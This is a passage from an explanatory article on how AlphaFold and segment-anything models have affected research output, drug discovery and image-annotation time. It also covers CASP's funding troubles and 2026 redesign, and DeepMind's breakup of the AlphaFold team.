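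Christine Orengo, a computational biologist at University College London, said that researchers would first have to evaluate the predictions. Martin Steinegger of Seoul National University, who worked on the viral survey, wanted to know how well ESMFold2 handles proteins very different from known ones, because his team had found the first ESMFold weak on them. The size of the atlas does not show this. Biohub provided better evidence by using the model to design antibodies and other binding proteins, a high proportion of which worked when researchers made and tested them. But those designs target well-studied human proteins, so their success provides little evidence about obscure soil proteins.

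### Who benefited, and what they studied

If AlphaFold makes experiments easier, researchers who use it might complete more of them. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson (2025), in *AI in Science*, compared researchers who built on AlphaFold 2 with other structural biologists who had similar earlier records. The AlphaFold group submitted 45–49% more experimental structures but published only 2.5% more papers, a gain similar to that of researchers who adopted other leading new methods.

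The large increase in structures could be compatible with Hill and Stein's flat totals. If one depositor in five used AlphaFold and submitted 45% more structures as a result, the total would rise by 9%, which might be hard to distinguish from ordinary fluctuations. Alternatively, AlphaFold may have appealed to people who were already becoming more productive. Hill and Stein cite a 2026 study of scientists' careers by Yu, which found that highly productive structural biologists were more likely to adopt AlphaFold.

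Matching reduces this problem but cannot remove it, because databases leave out some differences between laboratories, such as their budgets or plans. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson acknowledge that their study cannot establish cause and effect. They also counted anyone who had cited AlphaFold as influenced by it, which probably overstates how many people used it regularly.

The Innovation Growth Lab, which carried out the study, acknowledges support from Google DeepMind. The study's figure covers all experimental structures, but Google DeepMind (2025) described it as an increase of over 40% in "novel experimental protein structures". Ampudia Vicente and Richardson measured novelty separately and found that AlphaFold users' structures tended to be less like known ones, though some of those results were statistically weak.

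Hill and Stein avoided comparing researchers by comparing proteins. They followed 546,646 proteins from a carefully curated database, about 8% of which already had an experimental structure when AlphaFold's predictions appeared. For these, a prediction added little. For the rest, it was often the first detailed view of the structure. Hill and Stein counted papers about each group, leaving out those that reported structures, and calculated the change in one group relative to the other:

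relative change = (papers on unsolved proteins, after ÷ before) / (papers on solved proteins, after ÷ before) − 1.

Research on the previously unsolved proteins rose by 16–25% relative to research on the others, and the figure for 2024 alone was 35–40%. The two groups had followed similar trends before 2021. By 2024, papers on the unsolved proteins also cited AlphaFold about 50% more often than papers on the others, so AlphaFold is the most likely cause of the rise.

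A relative increase does not mean that total research grew. Suppose that papers on unsolved proteins rise from 100 to 110 a year while papers on solved ones fall from 1,000 to 900. Papers on unsolved proteins have then risen by 1.10/0.90 − 1, or 22%, relative to papers on solved ones, even though the total has dropped by 90. The study is therefore good evidence that AlphaFold drew attention to neglected proteins, but weaker evidence about whether science as a whole sped up.

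One of Hill and Stein's examples shows how a prediction can lead to a discovery. Andrea Pauli's laboratory knew that zebrafish eggs need a surface protein called Bouncer for fertilisation, but not how Bouncer recognises sperm. AlphaFold's predictions drew attention to Tmem81, a protein with no known role in reproduction. The researchers proposed that Tmem81 and two other sperm proteins form a complex that binds to Bouncer, then confirmed this with further experiments.

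### Drug discovery

AlphaFold's effect on medicine is harder to see, partly because a structure helps with only some of the work of developing a drug. Hill and Stein describe the usual process. Researchers first establish that a protein plays a part in a disease, for example by disabling its gene and observing the effect. They then search for molecules that bind to the protein and improve the most promising ones. Animal studies show how the body absorbs and breaks down the drug and whether it is toxic, and clinical trials test whether it is safe and effective in people.

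A predicted structure can suggest how a protein works, but its most direct use is in the search for drug molecules. Software can screen candidates by how well they fit the binding site, and chemists can see which changes might improve the fit. Even for this use, a structure is not enough. Entrants in CASP16 were no better at ranking molecules by binding strength when they had the experimental structures. Drugs also still have to be tested in animals and people, even if a model such as Isomorphic's IsoDDE handles unfamiliar complexes better.

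Hill and Stein looked for early effects in ChEMBL, a public database of experiments that measure how molecules act on proteins. They found no shift through 2024 towards proteins that had lacked a structure before AlphaFold. The estimate is imprecise because only 1% of the proteins in their sample had any such experiment on record. ChEMBL also omits most of the work that drug companies keep private, so a change that began in industry might not show up there.

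Hill and Stein doubt the explanation that laboratories had already determined the structures of nearly all the useful drug targets, because approved drugs act on only about 15% of the roughly 4,500 human proteins that may be suitable. They think it more likely that researchers do not yet understand the proteins whose structures were newly predicted well enough to know which are worth targeting. Disease research on those proteins had increased markedly by 2024, so drug research may follow.

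It is too early to judge AlphaFold by approved drugs. Developing a drug typically takes 10 to 15 years, so a project that began when the predictions appeared in 2021 would normally finish between 2031 and 2036. The HIV drug saquinavir, approved in 1995, took about six years to develop, but regulators had shortened their procedures because of the AIDS epidemic. Hill and Stein considered it too soon to expect an effect even on the number of drugs in trials, and did not test for one.

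Ampudia Vicente and Richardson found that papers that built on AlphaFold 2 were almost twice as likely as other structural biology papers to be cited in clinical publications. But researchers and laboratories that used AlphaFold had no such advantage, so the link may depend on which papers cite AlphaFold. A clinical article can also cite a paper for background, so these counts do not show that AlphaFold helped find any drug now in trials.

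### Time saved in labelling images

People who label images have changed how they work more visibly than structural biologists have, and several studies have timed their work. The best-controlled study is Oehme, Boysen and colleagues' *Orchestrating segment anything models to accelerate segmentation annotation on agricultural image datasets* (2026). Fourteen agricultural experts outlined the kernels on photographs of maize, using the methods in random order so that practice would not favour any of them. Outlining a kernel took 9.7 seconds by hand and 2.1 seconds with SAM, a saving of 78%. SAM 2 reduced the time to 1.6 seconds on pairs of overlapping photographs, where it could carry masks from one image to the next.

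The experts still had to accept or reject the masks the model proposed, click on kernels it had missed, and draw any it could not outline. After the software transferred masks to a second photograph, they removed the bad ones.

SAM 2 also needed preparation. Oehme and colleagues scored its automatic proposals from 0 to 1, penalising missed kernels more heavily than false alarms. It scored only 0.05 with its standard settings, and 0.74 after they tried 721 combinations of settings on ten labelled images. The time per kernel does not include this work.

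Specialists have reported savings on harder images too, though with fewer people:

- **Breast tumours.** In *Development and validation of an interpretable ensemble model*, two radiologists outlined tumours in 50 patients' scans by hand and with a medical version of SAM, a week apart. The average time fell from 15.3 to 2.8 minutes. A senior radiologist checked every automated mask, and the study excluded cases in which more than 20% needed correction. A hospital could not leave out its difficult patients.
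- **Avalanches.** *Promptable Foundation Models for SAR Remote Sensing* (2026) reports that one geoscientist marked avalanches on 25 radar images about 60% faster with a tool based on SAM. The images were matched, which makes the comparison fairer, but other experts might save more or less.

Practice can distort such results if everyone uses the methods in the same order. *From Human Corrections to Learned Segmentations* (2026) criticizes a well-known timing study of MedSAM, another medical version of SAM, for using a fixed order and having few participants.

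Inaccurate masks can still save annotators a lot of time. In *Speeding up the annotation process in semantic segmentation industrial applications* (2026), expert annotators either started from scratch or corrected masks from a deep-learning model. Correcting was 78% faster on average. On the most complex type of image, the masks had a mean IoU of only 32%, but correcting them saved 73% of the time. The model tended to fill in the large, common regions, so the experts could concentrate on the small, important ones.

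How much correction people do also depends on how accurate the labels have to be. In *Reducing manual workload in CT and MRI annotation*, Misera, Nebelung and colleagues (2026) simulated annotators who gave SAM 2 a box on the middle slice of a scan and then checked its masks on the other slices. The simulated annotators accepted 30% of the thigh bone masks and 53% of the liver tumour masks unchanged. Models trained on the resulting labels did about as well as those trained on the original labels, with median Dice scores of 98.5% against 98.7% for bones and 77.3% against 77.0% for tumours.

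SAM 2's masks were accepted more often for tumours than for bones, but SAM 2 was not better at segmenting tumours. The simulation required a Dice score of at least 98.4% for bones but only 74.0% for tumours, along with a separate check of the edges. When Misera and colleagues raised the tumour threshold to 85.8%, the share of tumour masks accepted fell to 31%. No people took part, so the study can suggest how many masks might need no editing, but it did not measure how much time a radiologist would save.

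Some parts of an object still need manual work. In *Human-in-the-Loop Atlas-Based 3D Asset Segmentation for Interactive Content Workflows*, Kühn, Sinha and colleagues (2026) used SAM 2 to divide digital models of eight museum pieces into parts. Seven took between 15 and 35 minutes each. A medieval sword needed little correction, but on the head of Michelangelo's David they had to mark the eyes and ears largely by hand, because the marble has almost no variation in colour. SAM 2 also tended to merge an angel's wings with its body. Kühn and colleagues did the work themselves and did not time a fully manual method, so their test shows where SAM 2 needs correction but not how much time it saved.

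In all these cases people decide what to label and whether a mask is good enough. This fits the task Meta set in 2023, but it means the savings do not show how well the model would work unattended.

### CASP and DeepMind since the announcement

A field that funders consider finished might lose its money. CASP came close to closing in 2025, but the reason is unclear. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) record for its grant, *Center for Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP)*, lists $638,990 for the 2023 financial year and an end date of 31 May 2025. According to a news story that a volunteer posted on the Rosetta@home message board that July, CASP had run out of NIH money and was relying on emergency support from the University of California, Davis. The story said this support would end on 8 August and that the university had told the two researchers who ran the programme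 that they would lose their jobs within weeks.

The belief that AlphaFold had solved the problem could have made the contest seem less urgent, but there is no direct evidence that it influenced the NIH. A general fall in NIH awards is another possible explanation. The blog post *Trump science funding cuts shake the foundation of U.S. research* (2025) cites an analysis by the health news site STAT, which found that the NIH made 11.6% fewer awards in the first nine months of 2025 than in the same period of 2024. CASP could therefore have been refused funding even if reviewers thought its work was as important as ever.

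CASP went ahead in 2026, and its design is better evidence of what specialists think remains to be done. Its stated main goal was to encourage breakthroughs where deep learning "has yet to deliver". Ordinary single proteins no longer had their own category. Single proteins now belonged to a category for difficult structures, alongside large and complicated complexes, though the organisers still ranked entrants on them separately, as Mao and Yang reported.

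The tests of confidence estimates changed in the same way. The organisers had dropped the test of outside methods on single proteins, and for the first time they asked entrants to estimate the accuracy of their own models of RNA, DNA and proteins with bound drug-like molecules. They also described molecules that take several shapes as a major area of expansion, and planned to check some predictions for these molecules against several kinds of lower-resolution data.

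These choices support the claim that prediction works well for most single proteins, since the organisers know the results well and no longer think ordinary cases deserve much of the contest's effort. But they also chose categories for their practical importance, so the list does not cover every unsolved problem. CASP noted in its call for targets that the narrower focus made suitable structures harder to find. With fewer ordinary proteins in the contest, later rounds will also provide less evidence about how often programs fail on them.

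DeepMind has also dissolved the AlphaFold team, as Scientific American's *DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team. Here's why scientists aren't alarmed* reported in August 2026. Some members had left, and others had moved to different projects at Google or to Isomorphic Labs, in many cases more than a year earlier. Debora Marks, a computational biologist at Harvard Medical School whose research helped lead to AlphaFold, approved of the decision, asking, "Why would you carry on if you were already done?"

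Completion may not have been the only reason. AlphaFold brought Google prestige but little direct revenue, and the decision to make it free had reportedly caused friction within the company. John Moult of CASP was not surprised either, and said DeepMind had achieved what it set out to do. He expected little effect on the field, since other groups were already developing their own versions. But he said the problems of predicting how proteins change shape and how other molecules bind to them "certainly aren't fully solved yet".
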